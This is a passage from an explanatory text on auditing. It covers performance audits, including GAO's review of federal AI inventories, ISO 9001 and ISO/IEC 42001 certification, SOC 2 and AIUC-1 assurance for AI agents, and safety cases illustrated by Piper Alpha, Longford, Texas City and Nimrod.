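- **Cause:** The ministry paid contractors for each completed home and did not require an inspection, so the contractors had no reason to turn anyone away.
- **Effect:** The ministry spent about $14 million on homes that saved almost no gas.

The other 3,000 homes cut their gas use by about 20%. If all the homes used similar amounts of gas, that is a 6% cut across the scheme, which matches the earlier result. Knowing the cause, the auditor can recommend an inspection before each approval. Without knowing it, the auditor might have recommended thicker insulation, which would have made the scheme more expensive and done little for the 7,000 homes.

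Auditors need good evidence for each element. Here, that evidence could include a physical check of some lofts, the ministry's payment records, and interviews with installers. GAO considers interviews more reliable when people can speak freely, so the auditor should ideally interview the installers without their employer present. If the ministry's figures are unreliable, the auditor can look for other sources, narrow the question, or report the poor data as a finding.

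The cause is often the hardest element to establish. According to Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, course material from an American training provider, performance auditors have spent most of their effort on "traditional" findings, which compare a condition with criteria. Fewer findings are "impact findings", which establish which results a programme caused. The comparison with homes outside the scheme produced an impact finding. An auditor who had looked only at the insulated homes would have attributed the effects of the mild winter to the scheme.

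### An audit of government AI

In a December 2023 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO applied this method to how federal agencies manage their use of AI. It examined how far 23 civilian agencies had carried out federal requirements on AI, including a requirement to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The criteria came from a law, presidential orders and official guidance, so GAO did not have to construct its own.

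Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some omitted required details, such as whether a system was still in development, and two included items that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO thought the government would have trouble managing its use of AI without an accurate list.

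A 2020 law required the White House budget office to issue guidance on AI, after which agencies were to publish plans for following it. GAO found that the office had missed its deadline by about two years and had issued only a draft, so agencies could not complete their plans. GAO recommended that the office issue the guidance. In all, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

The audit mostly covered compliance and management, and GAO did not test whether the AI systems worked well or treated people fairly. A complete inventory would help someone decide which systems to test, though it would not replace the tests. It would also make later counts more meaningful. In July 2025, GAO reported that AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, but some of this rise may reflect better reporting.

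Auditors have also had to develop criteria for AI. In 2021, after consulting experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations, GAO published a framework of questions and audit procedures under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. The Australian National Audit Office took a system-oriented approach in a February 2025 report, which examined whether the country's tax office had effective arrangements for adopting AI. It concluded that the arrangements were only partly effective. For example, most of the AI models in use lacked a completed data-ethics assessment. The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. Audit offices have legal powers over public bodies that they generally lack over a private AI developer.

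### Whether performance audits change anything

Audit offices usually measure their impact by the share of recommendations that agencies carry out and by the money saved. In its *FY 2024 Performance and Accountability Report*, GAO claimed $67.5 billion in financial benefits for the year, or about $76 for every dollar it cost. It also reported that agencies had carried out about 70% of the recommendations it had made four years earlier.

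GAO produces these figures about its own performance and judges its results against targets it sets itself. It generally bases its savings estimates on figures from agencies or other outside sources, which makes them more credible than a simple estimate of its own value. But it is hard to know what agencies would have done without the audit. For example, the White House budget office issued its AI guidance in March 2024, three months after GAO recommended it, but a presidential order of October 2023 had already required the office to do so within 150 days. GAO can reasonably count the recommendation as carried out, but the order better explains the timing.

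A high rate of implementation can also mean that the recommendations were easy. The insulation ministry could carry out the auditor's recommendation by adding a loft inspection to its rules, but nothing would improve if inspectors then approved every home without looking in the loft. ISSAI 3000 therefore requires auditors to return after a reasonable time and examine whether the body has fixed the underlying problem. A follow-up audit is better evidence of impact than the implementation rate, but it costs more.

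### Whether the auditor makes policy

The main objection to performance audit is that an unelected auditor who chooses the criteria is partly deciding what the government should achieve. Suppose the insulation law had a second aim, to create work for builders in poor regions. The scheme might be a success by that measure, since builders were paid for insulating warm homes as well as cold ones. An auditor who reports only on gas use has in effect put one aim above the other. A rule against questioning policy objectives doesn't prevent this, because the auditor hasn't questioned either objective.

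Several safeguards limit the auditor's influence. Under ISSAI 3000, the auditor must identify the criteria and their sources in the report, so readers can see that the criteria omit jobs. The ministry can raise the omission when the auditor first discusses the criteria with it and can comment again on the draft report. If the auditor rejects those comments, it must record why. Recommendations must not take over management's responsibilities, and most audit offices cannot enforce them. The legislature can still decide that the jobs were worth the money.

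These safeguards work fairly well when a programme has clear aims and an agency willing to defend them, but less well when the aims are vague. The auditor may then rely on general principles of good management, which tend to favour written plans, targets and regular reviews. An agency may find it awkward to argue publicly against having a plan. The safeguards also do little about the choice of topics, since there is no report to dispute if the office never examines a programme.

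The objection is partly right, because auditors' choices affect which aims and failures get attention. But if auditors could examine only programmes with precise official targets, a ministry could avoid scrutiny by not setting any. It seems better to let auditors propose criteria and require them to defend their choices in public, provided that elected politicians keep the power to disagree.

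## Management systems and their certification

An auditor who certifies a management system, meaning an organisation's policies, procedures and reviews, starts from a published list of requirements, whereas a performance auditor often has to work out what good management would look like in the programme. The same list can apply to a bakery, a hospital and a software company. The best-known management system standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. *ISO 9001:2026*, from the American national standards body ANSI, reports that the standard reaches more than one million organisations in 189 countries.

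A certificate to ISO 9001 records a certifier's conclusion that an organisation's quality management system meets the standard, not that its products are good. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the current edition, describes the requirements as generic and meant for any organisation, whatever it supplies. They don't tell a bakery, for example, what temperature the middle of a loaf should reach. The bakery has to find out what its customers and the law require, plan how to deliver it, check the results and deal with failures. It can get a certificate for reliably supplying the cheap, dense rolls it agreed to supply, but even an excellent bakery may not get one if it relies on the head baker's memory instead of recording its checks.

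A buyer can still learn something about the bread from the certificate, because the auditor should ask questions if customers keep returning it. But the auditor does not normally test the bread, and the rules for certifiers forbid the bakery to print the certification mark on its wrappers, where shoppers could think it means the bread itself was certified. A buyer should also check the scope on the certificate, which lists the activities and sites covered, because the bakery could certify its bread factory but not its cake shop.

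### From weapons contracts to ISO 9001

Management-system standards began with armies that bought complicated equipment. If a missile is inspected only on delivery, bad welding is found late and at great expense, and some faults can no longer be seen. In 1959 the US Department of Defense issued MIL-Q-9858, which required contractors to run a quality programme covering all their work. NATO adopted similar requirements in the late 1960s, and Britain's Ministry of Defence followed in the 1970s.

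Large civilian buyers copied the idea and sent their own assessors to their suppliers, so a valve maker could have several customers auditing the same factory against slightly different lists of requirements. In 1979 the British Standards Institution published BS 5750, a common list for civilian industry. One audit by an independent certifier could then satisfy many customers. ISO based its 9000 series of 1987, including ISO 9001, closely on BS 5750. The German certifier DQS issued the country's first ISO 9001 certificate in 1986, based on the draft standard, according to its release *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht* (2026).

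The same approach then spread to other aims, usually by way of a British standard:

| Aim | Forerunner | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | BS 7750 (1992) | ISO 14001 (1996) |
| Information security | BS 7799 (1995) | ISO/IEC 27001 (2005) |
| Occupational safety | OHSAS 18001 (1999) | ISO 45001 (2018) |

These standards now share an outline. An organisation must define what its management system covers, give its leaders responsibility, plan for risks, provide staff and training, control its operations, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. The standards mostly leave the level of performance to the organisation and the law. ISO 14001, for example, sets no emission limits, so two factories that do the same work can both hold certificates even if one pollutes more than the other.

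### The 2026 edition of ISO 9001

ISO published a new edition, ISO 9001:2026, on 16 September 2026. The German certifier TÜV SÜD (2026) reports that the basic principles have not changed. According to DQS, the most noticeable addition is that top management must actively promote a quality culture and ethical behaviour. The certifier LRQA also lists separate requirements for risks and for opportunities, and stronger requirements for planning and reviewing changes to the system.

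A bakery's culture is harder to audit than its oven log. TÜV SÜD expects auditors to look more for credible everyday practice than for extra documents, which is sensible because a bakery could quickly write a page about ethics. However, auditors have to use judgement to decide whether managers really promote ethical behaviour, so the new requirement is a less reliable criterion than most of the others.

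Organisations have three years to switch from the 2015 edition of ISO 9001. Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, has set the timetable. Accreditation bodies must be ready by 31 March 2027, certifiers must submit their transition plans by 30 June 2027, and from 31 March 2028 certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition. The transition ends on 30 September 2029. BPMA's *ISO 9001 and 14001 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that ISO also published a revised edition of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, in April 2026, with a transition to April 2029.

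### How a certification audit works

ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the rules that certifiers must follow in their audits. ISO 19011 gives advice on auditing any management system, and organisations also use it for their internal audits.

Suppose the bakery has 100 employees and wants an ISO 9001 certificate. The certifier first agrees the scope and works out how long the audit should take. The table that accreditation bodies have long used sets about seven auditor-days for a company of this size, and the certifier can adjust this if the work is unusually simple or complicated.

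In stage 1, the auditor reads the bakery's main documents and usually visits briefly to see whether it is ready for stage 2. By then the bakery should have carried out an internal audit and a management review, in which senior managers look at complaints, audit results and targets and decide what to change. If it has done neither, the auditor will probably recommend postponing stage 2, because the system hasn't run long enough to examine.

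Stage 2 takes place on site. The auditor watches people work, inspects records and interviews staff at all levels, ideally where they work. The bakery's quality manager can describe the official procedure for a low oven reading, but interviewing the night-shift baker shows whether the staff who use the ovens know it.

The auditor also follows *audit trails*, which resemble the financial auditor's walkthrough. The auditor might pick one supermarket order from May and trace it to the recipe, the batch, the oven log, the training record of the baker who signed the log, and the delivery note. A trail that crosses several departments can reveal missed checks at the handovers, where each department thought another was doing the check.

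A failure to meet a requirement is a *nonconformity*. It is *major* if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and *minor* if it does not. Several minor nonconformities against one requirement can add up to a major one. The grade, like a finding of material weakness in financial controls, describes the state of the system rather than the amount of harm.

The auditor recommends a result, but someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit must decide. The certificate usually lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once each calendar year for a shorter *surveillance audit*, which for this bakery would take two or three days. It covers only part of the system, but always includes complaints, internal audits and earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, a renewal audit covers the whole system again.

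### A thermometer out of date

During stage 2, the auditor checks the log for oven 3. It is complete, and the bakers have held back batches when the reading fell below 220 °C. The auditor then asks how the bakery knows the thermometer is accurate. ISO 9001 requires an organisation to calibrate or verify its measuring equipment at set intervals where it needs traceable measurements. The bakery's own procedure calls for calibration once a year, but the sticker on this thermometer shows it was last calibrated 20 months ago.

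The auditor checks the other five ovens and finds their thermometers in date. Because only one of the six thermometers is out of date, the auditor records a minor nonconformity, stating the requirement, the evidence and how the two differ. The auditor may not tell the bakery how to fix the problem, because the certifier would then be checking its own advice at a later audit.

The bakery calibrates the thermometer the next day and writes back that it has reminded staff to be careful. The certifier rejects this reply because calibration is only a *correction*, which fixes the immediate problem. The bakery must also take a *corrective action*, which removes the cause so that the problem does not recur.

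The bakery checks again and finds that the thermometer reads 4 °C too high, so a logged 220 °C was really 216 °C. The quality manager goes back through 20 months of entries and finds nine batches that the bakers should have held back. Spot checks at the time had measured the centre of those loaves at above 95 °C, so the supermarket got what it ordered, though partly by luck.

The manager then asks why nobody noticed and learns that the technician who arranged the calibrations had kept the dates in a private spreadsheet and retired last winter. The other five thermometers were in date only because they were not due until next month, and the annual check of the flour scales had already lapsed. The bakery moves all the dates into its maintenance software and assigns the task to a job role instead of a particular person. The certifier accepts this plan and issues the certificate.

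The nonconformity is still open at this point. At the first surveillance audit, the auditor picks several thermometers and scales and finds that their calibration is in date. The auditor then asks the new technician what happens when a reminder arrives during a holiday, and the technician says that a colleague receives it too. The auditor closes the nonconformity about a year after finding it.

If the auditor had found that no one was calibrating any of the thermometers, the nonconformity would probably have been major. The certifier would then have had to verify that the problem had been fixed, not just accept a plan to fix it, before issuing the certificate. If it could not verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it would have had to repeat that stage.

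### The body above the certifier

An *accreditation body* checks the certifier. Britain's is UKAS, and ANAB is one of those in the United States. The accreditation body reads some of the certifier's files, examines the competence of its auditors, and sends assessors to watch some of them at work. Accreditation bodies also assess one another, so that a buyer in Japan can rely on a certificate from Brazil.

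Accreditation of certifiers is generally voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can sell a document that looks much like any other ISO 9001 certificate. The accreditation body does not repeat the certifier's audits. Accreditation therefore gives a buyer reason to think that the certifier usually works properly, but does not confirm that the auditor made a specific check in a particular audit. Whether certified organisations perform better is a separate empirical question.

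### ISO/IEC 42001 for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body IEC published in December 2023, applies the same model to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Much of it follows the common outline, with leadership, internal audits and management reviews. The requirements most relevant here are to assess the risks of the organisation's AI, decide how to treat them, and carry out *impact assessments*, which consider what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society.

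An annex lists 38 reference controls on subjects such as data, documentation, the life cycle of AI systems and dealings with suppliers. The organisation compares its own controls with this list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which records the controls it uses and justifies any it leaves out.

An auditor of a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might follow one version of the software from its stated purpose to its training data, tests and release. The impact assessment should consider applicants whom the software ranks unfairly, and the auditor would look for evidence that someone acted on its findings. But the standard gives no maximum error rate. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so this is almost purely a process audit, in which the auditor examines whether the company has a sound procedure and follows it.

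A certifier with long experience of factories may not know enough about AI to audit an AI management system well. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, therefore adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. It sets out what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate how long an audit should take. Certifiers issued the first certificates to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, before these rules were published.

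### Frontier developers with certificates

Several frontier developers announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2024 and 2025. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other companies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. Schellman (2026) describes itself as the first certifier to gain ANAB accreditation for this standard. Microsoft announced a certificate in 2025 for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, and Google's certificate covers cloud products that include Gemini in its Workspace office software. Other developers may have gained certificates since. Each certificate lasts three years if the surveillance audits go well, so those from 2024 come up for renewal in 2027.

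Most of these scopes list products that businesses buy, which makes sense because business customers are the ones who ask for certificates. A certificate for an office assistant covers the management of that assistant, but not necessarily the research group that trains the next model or the staff who use that model inside the company before customers do. The name of Anthropic's certified management system sounds broader, but a reader would need the exact scope and the statement of applicability to know whether it covers that research and internal use.

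### SOC 2 reports

Business customers of AI companies also often ask for a SOC 2 report. SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is an attestation engagement, not a certification. A company describes a service and its controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory.

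In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months. The customer receives a list of the auditor's tests and their results. If the company failed to remove a former employee's access on time, the customer can usually read about it, whereas an ISO certificate does not mention nonconformities. The company normally restricts who may see the report, so the public learns less from it.

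The AICPA's reviewers also check how well accounting firms do this work. The Journal of Accountancy notes that these reviewers have received guidance on the particular risks of SOC 2 engagements.

SOC 2 criteria cover how a service is run, so an AI model could give dangerous answers on a system with sound passwords, backups and access rights. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that a draft revision of the criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

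### AIUC-1 and the pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering customers and issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard covers six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society.

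Product testing is central to AIUC-1, unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes four steps, which typically take four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps the company close them, and tests the agent with attacks and misleading requests. An auditor then examines the evidence. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does this work, the auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs. Schellman adds that AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. An agent can change whenever someone updates its model or instructions, so quarterly tests seem a better fit than an annual visit.

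In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. A customer could learn both whether the company controls access to its service and whether the agent resisted attempts to make it leak data. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

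| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | Controls over a service | A particular agent and its safeguards |
| Source of the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Tests of the AI itself | Not required from the auditor | Not required from the auditor | Yes, repeated quarterly |
| Result | Certificate from a certifier | Opinion from an accounting firm | Certificate from AIUC |

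The independence of the combined review depends on AIUC, which wrote the standard, helps companies meet it, runs the tests, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. Sensiba, for example, earned full accreditation after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not consult on the management systems it certifies. AIUC's insurance business might give it a reason to be strict, because an insurer that approves bad agents loses money when it has to pay for the damage. This incentive applies only where AIUC insures the agent and the policy covers the kind of harm in question.

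So far, the certificates mainly concern business products. When KPMG announced the certification of its own agentic system, it named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders, whose products are used for tasks such as customer service, legal work and programming. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC itself argues for "deployment-specific" conclusions. A certificate for a customer-service agent is therefore not a judgement on the company that trained its underlying model.

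### The severe-risk decisions left out

Frontier developers also make decisions that could affect people who never buy their products. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes what developers' safety frameworks have in common. The frameworks commit developers to evaluate whether a model is nearing a dangerous level of capability, to protect its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, to limit misuse after release, and to halt if these measures are insufficient.

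None of the audits above requires the auditor to judge the main decisions behind those commitments:

- whether the developer set the dangerous level of capability in the right place;
- whether its evaluations could have missed a dangerous ability;
- whether the safeguards against catastrophic misuse are strong enough for release;
- whether the developer should stop training a model or using it internally.

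An auditor working to ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 may test who can access a model's weights, if the weights are in scope. But access controls that are good enough for customer records may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and neither standard specifies which attackers a frontier developer must withstand. AIUC-1 includes a control on catastrophic misuse, which CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* quotes as "implement or document guardrails to prevent AI-enabled catastrophic system misuse". A company that builds an agent on someone else's model might only be able to document the model developer's guardrails, which doesn't establish whether they are adequate.

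ISO/IEC 42001 has the most room for these decisions, because a developer could include severe risks in its risk and impact assessments. An auditor could then ask for the record of a release decision and check who approved it. The criteria are again the difficulty. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare the frameworks with international risk management standards, which are closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. They find that those standards are systematic but often abstract, and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The frameworks are more concrete about capability thresholds but often don't give reasons for them. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer followed its procedure at every step and still have no basis for saying that the threshold was safe.

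A narrow scope can mislead even when the audit is sound. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that if major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She runs Schellman, which sells these audits and would benefit from demand for broader ones, but the warning is correct. A company can truthfully advertise an accredited certificate for responsible AI management even if the certificate covers only one office assistant.

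## Safety management systems and safety cases

Quality auditors can learn from late deliveries and customer complaints, but auditors of oil platforms, chemical plants and airlines worry more about disasters that may never happen at the site they are visiting. An oil platform can run for decades without a major explosion even if its operator handles gas carelessly, so a regulator can learn very little about its safety by counting explosions. Many regulators therefore require operators to have a *safety management system*, a management system for preventing accidents. Some also require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

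### From equipment rules to managing hazards

For more than a century, British safety law required employers to take specific precautions, such as putting guards on particular machines. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens, a former head of the state coal board, concluded that there was too much law of this kind. History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens* cites the committee's count of nine main groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of rules beneath them. New rules took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen. There were also too few inspectors to enforce them. Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, the record of a parliamentary debate, cites 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, or about 310 factories each.

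The committee also thought that detailed rules made employers and workers apathetic, because both came to see safety as the government's job. This diagnosis was controversial, but Parliament largely adopted the committee's remedy. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gave employers a general duty to protect their workers as far as was reasonably practicable, and more freedom to decide how.

The offshore oil industry changed later, after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, had expected it to be about hardware. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* quotes him as saying that he soon found the management of safety "running through everything". When his report came out in 1990, the energy secretary told Parliament that the existing regime had given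 too little weight to auditing how operators managed safety (Hansard, 1990). A speaker in a later debate said that offshore installations varied too much for detailed rules to cover every situation, and that such rules would hinder new technology (Hansard, 1991).

New regulations in 1992 required the operator of every installation in British waters to submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

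The United States regulates process safety at chemical plants and refineries without requiring employers to get a safety case accepted by the regulator. *Process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. A 1992 federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), requires employers to analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain equipment and review changes before making them. OSHA (1995), the American workplace safety agency, told a chemical company that employers must also certify at least every three years that they have evaluated their compliance.

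The employer's own staff can carry out this audit. A parallel Environmental Protection Agency rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Compliance audits* (2024), requires at least one auditor who knows the process, a written report, a documented response to each finding and, in some cases, an outside auditor.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, brought its safety management requirements together in Annex 19, which has applied since 2013. Airlines, maintenance companies and other aviation organisations must have a safety management system with four parts: policy and objectives, risk management, assurance (checking that the precautions work) and promotion (mainly training and communication). The detailed rules for aircraft and pilots still apply.

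### How the system and the case differ

A safety management system belongs to an organisation and runs continuously. On an oil platform, it determines who schedules inspections, how workers report a near miss, and which manager must approve a change to the pipework. A safety case makes a claim about one installation, for example that this platform is safe enough to produce gas in this field with this crew.

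A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The operator of an offshore platform might claim that a fire in the gas compressor would not kill anyone in the living quarters, because a wall will hold back the fire for 60 minutes and everyone can leave within 40. The evidence would include fire tests of the wall and evacuation drill times. If an auditor finds that the most recent night drill took 75 minutes, the argument fails, even if the wall would hold for the full 60 minutes and the company runs its drills on schedule.

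Under British offshore law, a safety case must show that the operator has adequate systems for managing health and safety, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It must also show that measures have reduced, or will reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. In general, this means an operator can reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

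A company can have a sound safety management system and a bad safety case, or the reverse. A platform with good routines for training and maintenance may have a bad safety case because nobody considered that a supply ship could hit it. A good safety case can also become false if the company stops testing the valves that the argument relies on. Researchers have proposed safety cases for AI models too, and the same two problems would arise there.

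### Following a hazard through its barriers

A *barrier* is anything that prevents or limits harm from a hazard. In a barrier-based audit, the auditor picks a major hazard, lists the barriers against it, and checks whether each would work when needed. *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing* (Blackmore and Shannon, 1995) describes a closely related method that HSE used in about 20 audits of offshore companies. The auditors took the main hazards from the safety case, worked out how human actions could cause an accident, and looked for evidence at the worksite. For a gas leak, the possible causes included opening a pipe without isolating it, inadequate leak testing, and losing track of which valves should be locked.

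An audit of the barriers against a gas leak on a platform might include the following checks:

| Barrier | Policy | Record | Check on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to work | Nobody opens a gas pipe until a supervisor confirms its isolation | Recent permits and signatures | Compare a permit in use with the valves at the job |
| Gas detectors and shutdown valves | A leak shuts off the gas automatically | Test dates and failures | Watch a test and ask who can override it |
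| Water deluge | Water cools the equipment in a fire | Flow tests | Run the system and count the blocked nozzles |
| Evacuation | Everyone can reach a lifeboat | Drill times | Ask a new worker to show the way |

For example, an auditor may find that a company's policy is to test its gas detectors every three months, and that its maintenance records show it does. The auditor watches a test, and the detector works. But the control-room operator explains that the night shift often overrides the automatic shutdown, because false alarms from two old detectors keep stopping production. The auditor asks the maintenance manager why the company hasn't replaced them and learns that head office has twice refused the money. If senior managers did not know what the refusal meant for safety, the fault lies in the company's management as well as in the control room.

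Blackmore and Shannon consider this last step essential. A local manager can correct workers who ignore the permit system, but that will not do much good if they ignore it because senior managers cut the training budget and closed the training department. In one audit, HSE found gas sampling points with open ends and no system for controlling overrides of the emergency shutdown. It traced such faults to offshore managers who had asked for training and not received it, a lack of company-wide maintenance standards, and a reorganisation in which the company had lost important skills. The company was enthusiastic about safety, and its internal audits reported high levels of compliance.

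The records alone could have misled the auditors. On one construction project they found complete quality-assurance documents for a fire detection system that was not there. On another, workers had installed valves upside down, so an emergency shutdown system could not work, although the company held full test records for it. One shift team had a record of training on a gas turbine, but it took place straight after a night shift and the team was too tired to take it in.

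This kind of audit depends heavily on judgement. Blackmore and Shannon say that official standards and codes cover few of the situations auditors meet, and that findings are hard to compare between companies. HSE's auditors therefore tested their expectations by debating them with the company before reaching a conclusion.

The auditor also has to consider whether one event could disable several barriers. If three barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together only once in a thousand times. But if whatever disables the first also disables the other two, all three fail together once in ten times. On Piper Alpha, managers had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a limited deluge system. In the 2018 speech *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*, Cullen says the first explosion made both useless.

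### Injury rates and leading indicators

Safety managers distinguish between *lagging indicators*, which count past harm such as injuries and explosions, and *leading indicators*, which measure the condition of the precautions. Leading indicators include the share of gas detectors that fail their tests, the number of overdue inspections, and the share of permits with missing signatures.

Lagging indicators give very little information about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance. The well-run plant has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, and the badly run one has about a 90% chance. By the same arithmetic as for a sample of payments, a plant would need about 300 years without an explosion to show with 95% confidence that its yearly risk is below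 1 in 100.

Minor injuries are common enough to count, but most have different causes from major process accidents. Better boots, for example, will reduce falls but do nothing about a corroded gas pipe. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel found that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to the journalist Izundu. The US Chemical Safety Board also investigated and urged BP to adopt new indicators, according to its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

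Leading indicators can give a warning while there is still time to act. Tests on Piper Alpha in May 1988, two months before the disaster, showed that about half the sprinkler heads in one module were blocked. However, leading indicators are easier to manipulate than a death count. A company that rewards managers for completing inspections on time may get quick, careless inspections. An increase in reported near misses could mean either that the plant has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to speak up.

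### What audits had said before four accidents

Auditors had examined most of the organisations behind the best-known industrial disasters. An audit may fail to prevent an accident because of faults in its scope, its evidence or the auditors' competence, or because the auditee did not follow up the findings. Official inquiries into four accidents found examples of each.

On Piper Alpha, the immediate problem was the permit-to-work system. CCPS's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), an American engineering body's summary of the Cullen report, explains that workers had removed the spare pump's relief valve for service and loosely fitted a metal blank in its place. The pump repairs and the valve work had separate permits, and neither mentioned the other. At the shift change, nobody told the incoming crew about the valve. That evening the working pump failed, the crew started the spare, and flammable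 liquid leaked past the blank.

Permits often lacked signatures and gas test results, and operators often signed off jobs without visiting the worksite, but the lead safety operator, who monitored the permit system, had reported no problems. Management did not check the system independently and took the lack of bad reports as a sign that all was well. A worker had died nine months earlier in an accident with similar causes, but the company's investigation did not examine the quality of shift handovers. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reports Cullen's criticism that government inspections in 1987 and 1988 were too superficial to test the platform's safety.

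The fault with the permit system lay in the evidence, whereas the problem with the fire pumps was that an audit recommendation was not followed up. The crew switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the water so that they would not start automatically. A fire audit in 1983 had recommended ending this practice, but the pumps were on manual on the night of the fire, and nobody could reach them.

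The accident at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, followed a much more favourable audit. In September 1998, a flow of warm oil stopped and part of the plant became cold enough to make steel brittle. When operators restarted the flow, a heat exchanger broke and the escaping gas caught fire. Two workers died, and much of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply. About six months earlier, a team from Exxon, Esso's parent company, had assessed the safety management system favourably. Yet Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study of the part of the plant where the accident began. It had planned one for 1995 and then put it off. In such a study, engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell.

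The Royal Commission into the accident found that Esso had not trained its operators to recognise the danger of cold metal. It also thought that running the management system had become an end in itself, separate from work in the field. The audit's main fault appears to have been its scope. It assessed how well the system was working but did not establish whether Esso understood the hazards of its oldest gas plant.

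In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker then reviewed safety at BP's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the panel's criticism that BP's audits concentrated on legal compliance and on whether the required systems existed. BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems made its refineries safe. HSE made a similar criticism of audits at Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in December 2005. Those audits had established that a system existed, but not whether anyone used it or whether it worked.

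BP's audits were too narrow in scope, but some auditors still found an important problem at Texas City. Between 1994 and 2004, the refinery had eight serious incidents involving its blowdown drums, the type of equipment that released the liquid in 2005, and did not investigate them effectively. Outside auditors reported in 2003 and 2004 that the refinery's system for investigating incidents was inadequate. An audit against ISO 14001, the environmental standard, also criticised managers for failing to prevent problems from recurring. The Baker panel found that BP sometimes did not track such deficiencies until they were fixed, so the follow-up at Texas City was also at fault.

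The fourth example concerns a safety case rather than an ordinary audit. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave says that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). His official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

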